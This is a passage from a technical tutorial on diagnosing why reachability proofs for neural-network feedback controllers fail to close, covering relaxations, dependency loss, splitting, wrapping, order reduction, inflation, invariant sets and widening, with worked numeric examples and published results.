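Now let a zonotope tool relax both neurons on [−r, r]. The parallelogram relaxation gives

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25rε₁,

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25rε₂,

with ε₁ and ε₂ between −1 and 1. The constant terms cancel in u, which leaves

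x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.2r(ε₂ − ε₁) + w.

The state contributes 0.4r to the next radius and the two enclosure error terms contribute another 0.4r, so L = 0.8.

A simpler tool computes the range of the control, [−0.8r, 0.8r], and adds it to the range of 1.2x. The next radius is then 1.2r + 0.8r + 0.1, so L = 2.0.

| Enclosure | L | Radii from r = 1 | Smallest radius that closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 | 0.167 |
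| Parallelogram relaxation | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Separate intervals | 2.0 | 2.1, 4.3, 8.7 | none |

The relaxation closes at once from radius 1, despite doubling L. The intervals never close, even if the disturbance is tiny.

A star with triangle relaxations does better than the zonotope here, giving L = 0.4. At x = r, the triangle fixes the neuron's output, while the parallelogram still lets it vary by 0.5r. The triangle is widest at x = 0, where the state adds nothing to the next radius.

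The zonotope's error stays proportional to r because both neurons switch exactly where the loop settles. A neuron that switches at distance b from that point adds an error of (r² − b²)/(4r) times its output weight when r > b, and none when r ≤ b. A run can therefore start with a large L and improve as the sets shrink past the switching points.

### Bounding the plant and the network together

The interval calculation treats the state and the control as unrelated, as the careless implementation in the first section does. This dependency loss can make a proof fail even for loops far more stable than the running example.

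Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give a linear example in continuous time. The plant is already stable without control:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,

and the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ makes it settle faster. They look for an invariant box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂. If u can take any value in its range over the box, no such box exists. At the point (0, ξ₂), the range includes u = 3ξ₂, which gives dx₂/dt = ξ₂ > 0, so the state leaves.

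A trajectory can leave the box only through a side, so bounding the controller on the sides is enough. On the side x₂ = ξ₂, the control is −3x₁ − 3ξ₂. Even if the tool bounds the two occurrences of x₁ separately, dx₂/dt is at most 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂. Together with the condition from the other sides, this proves that every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 1/2 and 5/4 is invariant. Substituting the controller into the plant first simplifies x₁ − 3x₁ to −2x₁, which raises the upper limit to 5/2.

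The same group compared three degrees of coupling for real networks in Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023), *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. The first method bounds the network over the whole box. The second computes linear bounds once for the whole box but evaluates them separately on each side of the box, and the third recomputes the bounds for each side. For ReLU networks, the third always gives the tightest sets and the first the loosest. The group tested all three on a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second method took about as long as the first, but its sets were much smaller and almost as small as the third's. With n state variables, the third method runs the network verifier n times per integration step instead of once.

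Bounding the network on the sides of the current box requires continuous-time feedback. A sampled controller holds its last command, so a state now on one side of the box may have been elsewhere when the controller last sampled it.

For sampled loops, the usual fix is to express the state and the control in the same variables, as in the linear plant of the first section, to keep track of how the control depends on the state. Nonlinear plants need polynomials for this. *POLAR* (2021) describes each reachable state by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval, and carries the polynomial through both network and plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) recomputes linear bounds for the network at every sampling time and writes them in the Taylor model's variables. In the running example,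 carrying linear bounds this way reduces L from 2.0 to 0.8, and what remains comes from the ReLUs.

Dependency loss also occurs inside the plant's formulas. For x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds (x₁ + x₂)² by [0, 4], but bounds the same function written as x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² by [−2, 4]. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, measured this kind of loss on a unicycle model, whose position changes by speed times the cosine or sine of the heading. One version of their tool bounded each product by interval arithmetic. The other used McCormick envelopes, four linear inequalities that relate a product to its two factors. After five control steps, the envelopes gave a reach set with a volume of 9.76 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.22 × 10⁻⁶ for intervals, and took 24 seconds instead of 20. Because the sets are four-dimensional, the interval version's sides were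 about 23 per cent longer on average, or roughly 4 per cent per step, which is more than a loop that contracts by 3 per cent per step could offset.

### Splitting

If the tool cuts the running example's interval at zero, both neurons are decided on each half. On [0, r] the network computes −0.8x exactly, so the next piece is [−0.1, 0.4r + 0.1]. The left half gives the mirror image. Together the two pieces cover [−0.4r − 0.1, 0.4r + 0.1], and L returns to 0.4.

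Splitting at zero doesn't repair the dependency loss of the interval tool. On [0, r] it still adds 1.2x in [0, 1.2r] to u in [−0.8r, 0], so the next radius is 1.2r + 0.1. To get L below 1, the tool has to cut further. With m equal pieces on each side of zero, the outermost piece gives

L = 0.4 + 0.8/m.

Splitting the interval into four pieces in total gives 0.8, the same as the relaxation gives on the undivided interval, and sixteen pieces give 0.5. But in six dimensions, four pieces per coordinate make 4,096 pieces, and the network bounds must be computed separately for each. It is usually better to try joint propagation first, then use splitting to reduce the error that remains.

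The tool should cut the set where doing so reduces error most. A cut at a neuron's switching point removes that neuron's error entirely, while a cut elsewhere only reduces it. But a network with many undecided neurons has many switching surfaces, and these rarely line up with the coordinate axes. Cutting along all of them produces the exact union of polytopes that Xiang and colleagues compute, which has exponentially many pieces.

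The number of pieces also multiplies from step to step unless the tool merges them. At every step, the method for the vehicle model takes the bounding box of all current pieces and divides it again, into 16 parts in the comparison above. This keeps the work per step constant, but each bounding box adds states that none of the pieces contained, which can make the sets grow again.

### Wrapping

Suppose a loop in the plane rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9. If the initial set is the square [−1, 1]², the exact reach set after one step is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at a distance of 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27, outside the square. After two steps the total rotation is 90 degrees, and the exact reach set is the initial square scaled by 0.81, which lies inside the initial square, so the containment test succeeds.

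A tool that stores only boxes replaces the diamond with its bounding box, which has half-width 1.27. The next step rotates this larger box, and the tool encloses the result in a new box. The half-width grows by a factor of 1.27 at every step and reaches about 11 after ten steps, while the exact set is then a square with half-width 0.35. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Here L = 1.27, even though every trajectory moves closer to the origin at every step and each box is the tightest possible one for the set it encloses.

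For a turn by an angle θ, the factor is 0.9(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which exceeds 1 for any angle between about 7 and 83 degrees. Tightening the network bounds has no effect, because this example has no bounding error. In their interaction-aware paper, Jafarpour and colleagues point out that in continuous time, too, even the tightest box bounds on the vector field can leave an error proportional to the size of the set. Such an error enters L rather than δ, so starting from a smaller set does not help.

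Splitting helps only if the tool keeps the pieces separate. If it cuts the initial square into 25 smaller squares and boxes each piece separately after each step, then after two steps all the pieces lie inside the initial square, reaching at most 0.97 from the origin in each coordinate. If the tool merges the pieces into one bounding box after the first step, the radius is again at least 1.27, however small the pieces were.

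Starting from a regular octagon avoids the problem without splitting the set into pieces. A 45-degree turn leaves the octagon unchanged, so the loop only scales it by 0.9, and the reach set falls inside the initial set after one step. The octagon is a zonotope with four generators. No parallelogram with fixed directions works for this loop, because the enclosing parallelogram grows by a factor of at least 1.27 per step whichever directions are chosen. However, a tool can turn the directions along with the set. It can then store the diamond without error as a turned square, and compare the reach set with the initial square at every second step, when the directions agree.

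The other repair is to box less often. Boxing every second step would be enough here, since the exact set is then a box anyway. For neural loops, Akinwande and colleagues' tool OvertPoly has a "concrete" mode, which computes a new box after every control step, and a "symbolic" mode, which encodes several steps in one mixed-integer program and boxes only the result.

The TORA experiment used the concrete mode. TORA is a cart with an actuator and has four state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The initial box had sides of 0.1. After 20 steps the box had a volume of 0.67, which means its sides averaged about 0.9, so it was too large to fit inside the initial one. The encoding treats every ReLU exactly, so none of this growth comes from relaxing neurons. Loose plant bounds explain little of it, because OVERTVerify, an older tool with tighter plant bounds,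 ended with a volume of 0.64. The remaining possible causes are enclosing the reach set in a box and the loop's own behaviour, and the published volumes do not separate their effects. The loop clearly matters, because the same plant with a newly trained network of the same size ended with a volume of only 0.00185.

For the unicycle, they switched to the symbolic mode and boxed the reach set only after every tenth step, five times in all. OvertPoly then proved in 3,941 seconds that the vehicle reaches its target, while OVERTVerify needed 16,348 seconds with the same schedule. On a six-dimensional aircraft model, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit by the time it combined three steps. OvertPoly combined 20 steps within the limit, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's.

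Combining steps also restricts the containment test, because the tool does not propagate the boxes inside a block. With ten steps per block, only the boxes at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on can serve as outer sets.

### Order reduction

A zonotope tool represents the turned square exactly, so it avoids wrapping until it needs order reduction. A common reduction method keeps the long generators and replaces the short ones with their bounding box. This boxes part of the set, which causes the same kind of loss as boxing all of it.

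To see the effect, add a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each coordinate to the turning loop. One tool keeps all generators, which makes 18 after eight steps. A second keeps the two generators that come from the initial square and puts everything else into a box at every step, so it never stores more than four. A third boxes the whole set. The half-widths after every second step are:

| Step | No reduction | Disturbance part boxed | Whole set boxed |
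|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 4.85 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 1.51 | 7.97 |

The set lies inside the initial square if its half-width is at most 1. The second tool's set passes this test at steps 2 and 4, but an analyst who first tests at step 6 finds no containment. The boxed part follows b⁺ = 1.27b + 0.05. It starts small and overtakes the shrinking part only later.

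More generators are not always necessary. After two steps, the turned disturbance generators are parallel to the newest ones, so they can be merged without loss. A tool that merged them would also need only four generators and would produce the half-widths in the first column. In general, a reduction loses least when the directions it keeps are close to those of the generators it removes. For a loop that turns the state, those directions are rarely the coordinate axes.

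Taylor-model tools have the same problem with their error intervals. One remedy is shrink wrapping, which absorbs the accumulated interval into a new polynomial set. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) explains that this temporarily enlarges the set but helps later, because the tool can again track how the state depends on its variables. With box-shaped sets, however, the added error becomes large in high dimensions. The paper's controllers solve an optimisation problem by gradient descent, so the state includes the digital variables of that computation as well as the physical ones. The paper wraps the two groups separately, so each box has fewer dimensions.

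### The size window of a nonlinear plant

Most plants are nonlinear, and a tool that encloses such a plant by a linear function makes an error that grows with the square of the radius. The recursion becomes

r⁺ = Lr + cr² + δ,

and the run closes if cr² − (1 − L)r + δ ≤ 0. The radius must therefore lie between the two roots

((1 − L) ± √((1 − L)² − 4cδ))/(2c).

With L = 0.8, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the containment test succeeds for starting radii from about 0.051 to 1.949. A radius of 1.9 shrinks to 1.891 at the next step. A radius of 2.5 grows to 2.64, 2.81 and 3.05 over the next three steps, and the growth accelerates. With δ = 0.1, only a radius of 1 passes the test, and with any larger disturbance no radius does.

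The window exists only if δ ≤ (1 − L)²/(4c), so L matters more than the other two constants. If joint propagation or splitting lowers L from 0.8 to 0.4, the largest permissible disturbance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas halving c would only raise it to 0.2.

For an unbounded-time proof, the initial set can be too small as well as too large. A proof up to a fixed horizon has no lower limit on the radius, because checking a larger initial set also covers any smaller one inside it.

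Splitting each coordinate in half divides the quadratic error by four, because each piece has half the radius. With δ = 0.01, this would raise the upper end of the window from 1.95 to 7.95. The calculation assumes that all of cr² is enclosure error. If some of it comes from the plant pushing distant states outwards, splitting will enclose that motion more tightly but won't remove it.

Higher-degree polynomials reduce the error on small sets, but their usefulness on large sets depends on how the tool chooses them. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. Taylor polynomials match the function at the centre of the set and converge only up to the distance of the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Beyond that distance, a higher degree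 makes the error larger. For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a common alternative to ReLU, the distance from z = 0 is π. Chebyshev polynomials fit the whole interval at once and have no such limit, although wider sets need a higher degree.

In one of their tests, the inputs to a sigmoid layer ranged over about [−5, 5]. The Taylor enclosure of the outputs was around 100 wide in each coordinate, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. The enclosure from the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree was visually indistinguishable from the true set. A tool could cut the Taylor enclosure off at 0 and 1, but the result would be a plain interval, with its dependency loss.

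Xie and Alanwar report closed loops for which the Chebyshev enclosures stayed bounded up to the horizon while the Taylor enclosures diverged. The choice between them makes no difference when the dynamics are polynomial, and 280 paired runs on two such systems gave identical sets. At high degrees, the size of the initial set was still limited, which they attribute to the box that holds the approximation errors rather than to the dynamics. Wrapping therefore limits the proof again once the polynomials are accurate enough.

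### Finding the cause from the radii

If the reach sets grow, an analyst can often tell the causes apart by estimating L at several steps and repeating the run with one setting changed.

| Cause | Sign in the sequence of set sizes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and network bounded separately | L above 1 from the first step, much the same for small and large initial sets | joint propagation |
| Undecided ReLUs | L changes with the number of undecided neurons | triangle relaxation, splitting at switching points |
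| Wrapping | steady growth that slows or stops when the tool boxes less often | turned directions, other shapes, several steps per box |
| Order reduction | sets shrink first and grow later, or jump whenever the tool reduces | less frequent reduction, more generators, better directions |
| Nonlinear plant error | L rises with the radius, so small initial sets shrink and large ones grow | smaller pieces, polynomials fitted to the whole set |

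For the nonlinear run started from 2.5, the estimates of L are 1.31 and then 1.34. For the interval run of the running example, every estimate is 2.0.

Before trying any repair, the analyst should simulate trajectories from the corners of the initial set. If both their spread and the computed sets grow from step to step, part of L comes from the loop, and better enclosures may not bring it below 1. If the spread shrinks while the computed sets grow, enclosure error is the likely cause. Trajectories from other states may behave differently, so this test is not a proof.

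The radii should be recorded separately for each coordinate, because growth in one coordinate is enough to prevent containment. A finite-horizon safety proof can still succeed despite such growth. In Akinwande and colleagues' cruise-control benchmark, which has six state variables and 50 steps, the established tool CORA proved in 4.8 seconds that the distance between the cars stays safe. Its final set had about 50 million times the volume of OVERTVerify's, which corresponds to sides about 19 times as long on average. The proof succeeded because the safety condition involves only some of the coordinates, so the sets could grow in the others. Akinwande and colleagues ran CORA at the lowest precision that still proved the property and estimated the volume of its set by sampling, so the comparison doesn't show the best CORA can do.

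## When the sets stay bounded but the test still fails

Suppose the running example starts in a smaller set, |x| ≤ 0.2, and the tool uses the parallelogram relaxation, so that r⁺ = 0.8r + 0.1. The next radii are 0.26, 0.308 and 0.346. They approach 0.5 without reaching it, so each set is larger than all the earlier ones and the test never succeeds. The relaxation causes this failure, because the loop's exact reach set after one step has radius 0.18 and lies inside the initial set.

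### Inflation

Starting from a larger set fixes this. From radius 0.6, the next radius is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.58, so the test passes after one step. This also proves the original loop safe, provided that the larger set contains the initial set and no unsafe state.

The first three radii, 0.2, 0.26 and 0.308, give L = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, and hence the limit δ/(1 − L) = 0.5, so there is no need to wait for the radii to level off. If the starting radius r is above this limit, the next radius is smaller by (1 − L)(r − 0.5). This gap is 0.02 for r = 0.6 but only 0.002 for r = 0.51, small enough that a slightly conservative containment test could fail. With a nonlinear plant, too much inflation takes the set outside the range of sizes in which it shrinks.

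In several dimensions, the analyst should enlarge all coordinates together. Take a loop whose computed radii follow

r₁⁺ = 0.5r₁ + r₂ + 0.1, r₂⁺ = 0.5r₂ + 0.1.

The bounds on the two coordinates approach (0.6, 0.2). Enlarging only the second bound to 0.25 gives (0.65, 0.225) at the next step, and the test fails because the first bound has grown past 0.6. Scaling both bounds by 1.1 gives (0.66, 0.22). The next step gives (0.65, 0.21), which fits inside the enlarged set, so the test passes.

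If the initial set is far from where the loop settles, a set large enough to contain both may include unsafe states. The analyst can then run the tool for k steps, inflate R_k and continue from there. The inflated set has to contain R_k but doesn't have to contain the initial set, and R_0 to R_{k−1} still have to avoid the unsafe states.

Whenever Müller and colleagues' tool simplifies a set, it also inflates it by multiplying the generators' coefficients by a factor of at least 1 and adding a constant. They explain that containment depends less on how tight a set is than on how much it tightens in one step, and a very tight set can't tighten much further. On one of their equilibrium networks, with 87 hidden values, the tool confirmed containment for all 100 test images. Without inflation, it confirmed containment for only 50, and the number of images whose classification it could certify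 fell from 30 to 9.

Inflation cannot help if safety requires |x| ≤ 0.4. With L = 0.8, the test closes only at a radius of 0.5 or more, and the original run already exceeds the limit at step 5, where it reaches 0.402. The exact loop is safe, so the problem is that the enclosure is too loose. To get δ/(1 − L) ≤ 0.4, the analyst must reduce L to 0.75 or less. Splitting at zero reduces it to 0.4, and the run then closes from the original radius of 0.2.

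### The inflation rule for linear loops

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w with w in W, a formula gives the amount of inflation. If the loop starts at zero, its reach set after s steps is the Minkowski sum

F_s = W ⊕ AW ⊕ ... ⊕ A^(s−1)W.

The term AW contains the possible effects of the second most recent disturbance, A²W those of the one before that, and so on. If the loop is stable and W contains zero, the sums of these terms grow towards the smallest closed invariant set. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) points out that methods for approximating this limit have to find a finite description of it, because in general the sums don't reach it at any finite s.

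Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, solved this by scaling. Let W be convex, and find a number of steps s and a factor α < 1 such that A^sW lies inside αW. Then the set

F_s/(1 − α)

is invariant. To see why, apply one step to it. The result is AF_s/(1 − α) ⊕ W, and AF_s is the sum of AW, A²W and so on up to A^sW. Replacing the last term by the larger set αW gives

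(AW ⊕ ... ⊕ A^(s−1)W)/(1 − α) ⊕ (α/(1 − α))W ⊕ W.

The last two terms add up to W/(1 − α), so the whole expression is F_s/(1 − α) again. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) states the same rule for the N-step reach set.

The rule works on the turning loop from the previous section, which rotates the state by 45 degrees, multiplies it by 0.9 and adds a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each coordinate. After one step, the square W has become a diamond that reaches 0.064 along the axes, so s = 1 fails. After two steps, it is the original square scaled by 0.81, so s = 2 works, with α = 0.81. F_2 has half-width 0.05 + 0.064 = 0.114, and dividing by 1 − α = 0.19 gives an invariant octagon with half-width 0.60.

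*Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) prints the sum with one term too many, up to A^sW. With the extra term, the resulting set for the turning loop has half-width 0.81 but its successor has half-width 0.87, so the set is not invariant.

A suitable s and α always exist if the loop is stable and zero lies in the interior of W. *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, by Raković, Mayne and colleagues, includes this condition when it restates the rule. If the disturbance acts on only one coordinate, W is flat, and A^sW may extend in directions that W does not for every s. The analyst can then add a small disturbance in the other coordinates, which is sound because it only enlarges W.

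Other methods fix the shape first and use an optimiser to find the size. *A One-step Approach* computes the smallest invariant polytope with chosen face directions by solving one linear program, and *Set operations and order reductions* does something similar for zonotopes with chosen generator directions. In its comparison on chains of integrators, the 2005 rule with zonotopes was fastest, but it produced sets about ten times as complex as those from the linear program. The polytope version became impractical beyond six state variables.

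### What does not carry over to ReLU loops

The proof of the rule adds up the effects of separate disturbances, which is possible only in a linear loop. A ReLU loop can also lose invariance when a set is scaled up. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + 1.5 ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Without the disturbance, the next state as a function of x has slope 0.5 below x = 1 and slope 2 between 1 and 2, and it equals 2.5 from x = 2 onwards. The set [−0.2, 0.2] is invariant. Scaling it by 5 gives [−1, 1], which is also invariant, but scaling it by 8 gives [−1.6, 1.6], which is not, because the state 1.6 moves to 1.7 even without a disturbance.

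A trajectory that starts at 2.5 stays between 2.4 and 2.6 forever. An invariant set around zero, inflated or not, therefore can't bound this trajectory unless it contains it from the start. Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2025), in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems*, raise this problem for loops made of several affine pieces, which include ReLU loops with a piecewise affine plant. Every trajectory of a stable linear loop eventually enters the inflated set, but this isn't guaranteed for a piecewise affine loop.

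The linear rule still holds inside a region where no neuron switches, once the analyst has moved the origin to the point where the loop settles. In the example, this region is x < 1. A proof can therefore combine the two methods by using the rule to compute an invariant set, checking that the set lies in the region, and running the tool until some R_k falls inside the set.

Kouramas, Raković and colleagues, in *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, go further by treating loops that switch between several matrices. Their method requires the undisturbed loop to settle under every switching sequence. The pieces of a ReLU loop rarely satisfy this, even when the loop behaves well. In the example, every trajectory stays bounded, but the piece with slope 2 is enough to violate the condition.

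### Working down from the safe states

Teichrib and Schulze Darup avoid growth towards a limit by starting from the largest set that could possibly be invariant. Let X be a box of permitted states. Their program computes

S_0 = X, S_{k+1} = Enc(S_k) ∩ X,

where Enc(S) is the enclosure of the successor of S. Each set lies inside the previous one, so the program only has to test whether Enc(S_k) lies inside X, which is easy for a box. If it does, S_k is invariant.

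The intersection discards states that have left X, so the proof covers only trajectories that start in the final set S_k. The analyst must check that this set contains the initial set. In the first example, X is the square [−10, 10]², and the state (−10, −10) leaves it in one step whatever the controller does. The method stops after one iteration with the invariant box [−7.3, 8.91] × [−10, 8.52], which excludes that state.

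The sets decrease only if the enclosures are monotone, meaning that a smaller set always has a smaller enclosure. Their enclosures are monotone because they solve mixed-integer programs to compute the exact extent of the successor in fixed directions. With the ReLU relaxations of earlier sections, S_{k+1} may extend outside S_k, and the analyst has to test containment in S_k itself.

Once the program has an invariant set, it continues from there to find a smaller one in which the loop settles. All the sets in this second run are invariant, so the program can stop at any time. Teichrib and Schulze Darup stop when the current set, divided by 1.001, lies inside its own successor. By monotonicity, the divided set also lies inside every later set, so no later set can be much smaller.

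In the first example, which has four affine pieces and a network with nine neurons, the second run took 51 steps. Each step required the set's extent in eight directions, and each extent required solving a program with 31 binary variables, for a total of 408 programs. The other example approximates a nonlinear plant by nine affine pieces and treats the approximation error, at most 0.1186 per coordinate, as a disturbance. Finding an invariant set took 19 iterations, and shrinking it took another 20 steps.

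### Widening

Widening also enlarges sets, but for a different purpose. It comes from abstract interpretation, which proves properties of programs by computing with sets of program states. When such an analysis merges each set with its successor, the merged sets may grow forever. To prevent this, widening replaces bounds that keep moving with larger ones.

The simplest form of widening replaces a moving bound with infinity. In the running example, the radius grows from 0.2 to 0.26 in the first step, so widening would give the whole real line, which is invariant but proves nothing about safety. A less drastic version raises the bound to the next threshold in a short list, such as 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The radius 0.26 then becomes 0.4. Its successor has radius 0.42, so the next radius is 0.8. The test now succeeds because the successor has radius 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74, which is less than 0.8.

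This always terminates, because each bound can move up the list only a finite number of times before it reaches infinity. But the resulting set may be too large to prove safety. If safety requires |x| ≤ 0.7, the result here is too large, even though a starting radius of 0.6 would have been enough. The analyst can shrink the invariant set by intersecting it with the enclosure of its successor. The intersection still contains every state the loop can reach from it, so it is also invariant. Repeating this step reduces the radius to 0.74 and then 0.692. The last set is within the safety limit and still contains the initial set, so the proof succeeds.

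Müller and colleagues distinguish their inflation from widening, which ends a sequence that would otherwise grow forever. Each of their sets extends beyond the previous one in some directions and falls short of it in others, rather than growing steadily, and the added margin lets one set contain the next. In a control loop, inflation enlarges a set toward a particular size, while widening moves to the next bound on a list.

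### A coordinate that drifts

No amount of inflation helps if one coordinate, such as a vehicle's position on a road, moves in the same direction forever. Any invariant set must be unbounded in that coordinate, so a tool that stores only bounded sets will never find one.

Dropping the drifting coordinate works if the other coordinates evolve independently of it. Let the state be (y, z), where z drifts, and suppose the next y depends only on the current y and the disturbance. Then every trajectory of the full loop, with z removed, is a trajectory of the smaller loop on y alone. If a set S is invariant for the smaller loop, the set of all states (y, z) with y in S is invariant for the full one. If the unsafe set does not depend on z either, the proof is complete.

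The analyst doesn't even have to repeat the run, because the reach sets with z removed are valid reach sets of the smaller loop. The same comparison is unsound if the network or the plant uses z. Take the loop

z⁺ = z + 1, y⁺ = ReLU(z − 10),

which starts with both variables at 0. Comparing only y, the run closes after one step with y = 0. But y rises to 1 at step 12 and keeps growing.

If the drifting coordinate does affect the others, a change of variables may help. Two vehicles' positions can both grow while their difference stays bounded. A motor's angle may enter the equations only through its sine and cosine, in which case the analyst can store it modulo 360 degrees. If z affects y only through a bounded term, the analyst can replace that term with a disturbance, though this makes the computed sets larger.

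### Periodic motion

Some loops settle into a cycle instead of a point. If the period of the cycle is not a multiple of the sampling time, a later set may never coincide with an earlier one, although the loop keeps passing through the same states.

Suppose the state moves around a circle once every 7.2 sampling periods, or 50 degrees per step, and the initial set R_0 is the arc from 0 to 60 degrees. The next two sets are the arcs from 50 to 110 and from 100 to 160. R_7, which runs from 350 degrees past zero to 50, lies inside the union of R_6 (300 to 360) and R_0, but not inside either one alone. Because all the arcs have the same width, one lies inside another only if they coincide, which first happens at R_36, after five full turns. If the period were an irrational multiple of the sampling time, no two arcs would ever coincide.

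With a wider initial set, a reach set falls inside the union of earlier ones sooner. An initial arc of only 40 degrees leaves 10-degree gaps between the sets after the first turn, and the test passes at step 15 instead of step 7. The analyst can also enclose the whole cycle in a single polygon and test whether the polygon's successor stays inside it, but the polygon includes the states in the middle of the cycle, which may be unsafe.

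With continuous feedback, the tool can choose a time step that divides the period. A sampled controller's sampling time is part of the system, so a proof that changed it would apply to a different loop. Even a step that divides the period may not be enough, because many cycles contract towards the circle but not along it. Any enclosure error along the circle then makes R_k extend past the ends of the earlier arc, and only the union or the polygon can complete the proof.

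In the recorded values, periodic motion appears as a set whose centre keeps circling while its size stays roughly constant. When this set is tested against R_0, the linear relaxation value dips once per turn but stays above 1.

### Sets covered only jointly

When several earlier sets together contain R_k, splitting R_k can make the test pass, depending on where the cut falls. Suppose R_k is [0.5, 2.5] and the earlier sets are [0, 2] and [1, 3]. Any cut between 1 and 2 gives two pieces that each fit inside one of the earlier sets, but a cut at 2.2 leaves [0.5, 2.2], which fits inside neither. If the earlier sets were [0, 1.7] and [1.7, 3], only a cut at exactly 1.7 would work. Repeated halving cuts at 1.5, 2, 1.75, 1.625 and so on, and would never land on 1.7. The tool should therefore cut along a face of one of the earlier sets.

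Before splitting, the analyst can draw points from R_k and check whether each lies in at least one earlier set. If any point lies in none of them, their union does not contain R_k, so splitting cannot help.

### A test that is too weak

In the opposite case, the current set does lie inside a single earlier one, but the containment test does not confirm it. This is likely when the linear relaxation value is only slightly above 1 and no search finds an outside point. An exact test may settle this. Alternatively, the analyst can enclose the current set in a parallelotope and continue from it, because the linear program is exact when the outer set is a parallelotope.

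A tool may also reject the pair because it uses a stricter order than containment, such as Goubault and Putot's. If the proof concerns only the current state, the analyst should replace that order with a plain containment test.

### A loop that is unsafe

The test may also fail because the loop can really reach an unsafe state. Simulation can show this, but random disturbances are a poor way to look for it. In the running example, a disturbance drawn uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1] gives the state a long-run standard deviation of 0.063. Holding the disturbance at 0.1 drives the state from 0 to 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156, and then towards 0.167. Simulations should therefore include extreme disturbances that push in the same direction for many steps.

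If a star or zonotope touches the unsafe set, a solver can return the coefficients of a point in the overlap. Provided that order reduction has not merged them, some of these coefficients give the initial state and some give the disturbances at each step, and together they define one trajectory to simulate. If that trajectory is safe, the overlap at that point came from enclosure error, though another point may still be a real violation.

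### An order for the diagnosis

1. **Look at the set sizes, coordinate by coordinate.** Growth that speeds up or continues at a constant factor calls for the repairs of the previous section. Growth that slows by a constant factor points to a limit, which three radii are enough to estimate. If the centre moves steadily in one coordinate, the analyst should check whether the others depend on it, and if the centre circles, test against the union.

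2. **Search for an escaping point.** A point of R_k outside the chosen earlier set rules out a weak test for this pair, so more computing time on it would be wasted. The analyst should then check the point against the other earlier sets. If no search finds an escaping point, an exact containment test is worth trying before anything else.

3. **Simulate from the corners of the initial set with extreme disturbances.** The simulated states show how far the loop is known to go, and the estimated limit shows how far the computed sets will go. In the running example, started at radius 0.2, the simulated states never exceed 0.2 and the computed radii approach 0.5. If safety permits more than 0.5, inflation can work. If the safety limit is between 0.2 and 0.5, the enclosures have to become tighter first. If a simulated state is unsafe, there is nothing left to prove.

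4. **Change one choice at a time and repeat the run.** Inflation should come first if there is room for it, because it needs no new code and little computation. After that, the analyst can change the outer set, the splitting, the relaxation and the order reduction, in whichever order steps 1 to 3 suggest. Changing two at once can hide an improvement. For instance, splitting may lower L from 0.8 to 0.4 while a coarser order reduction raises it again, and the radii would then suggest that splitting had no effect.

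## Complete proofs on trained controllers and what they cost

Researchers have completed few unbounded-time safety proofs for trained neural controllers, and most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments published by Bacci and colleagues in 2021. They report proofs for 11 of 11 bouncing-ball controllers, 20 of 22 cruise controllers and 4 of 6 controllers that balance a pole on a cart. A proof took less than three minutes on average. The networks are small, and the plants have two to six state variables. For two of the three plants, the published set-up is inconsistent with the published results, so those proofs need checking before anyone relies on them.

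### Successors from mixed-integer programs

Each controller chooses between two actions, such as braking and accelerating. Its network has one output per action, and the controller takes the action with the larger output. The tool divides the successor by action. For each piece of the current reach set and each action, it considers the states in which the network picks that action and encloses the states that follow. If the plant also switches between modes, as the ball does when it hits the ground, each mode becomes a separate case.

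The tool stores every piece as a template polyhedron, a set of linear inequalities whose directions the analyst fixes in advance. Boxes and octagons are special cases. A template with few directions may leave the polyhedron unbounded, which turns out to be useful. For each direction d, the tool finds the bound by maximising d·x⁺ under four conditions:

- the current state lies in the piece
- the network's input is the observed part of the state plus an allowed observation error
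- the output for the chosen action is at least as large as the others
- the next state follows from the plant's equations and an allowed disturbance

Each ReLU gets one binary variable, as in the exact encoding from the first section. Undecided ReLUs therefore make solving take longer, but they add no enclosure error and no extra pieces. With a linear plant, all the error comes from the shape of the template.

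The cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines, which a mixed-integer program cannot handle directly. The tool divides the range of angles and angular velocities into cells, bounds the equations on each cell by interval arithmetic, and adds one integer variable per cell to indicate which cell applies. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but require more integer variables.

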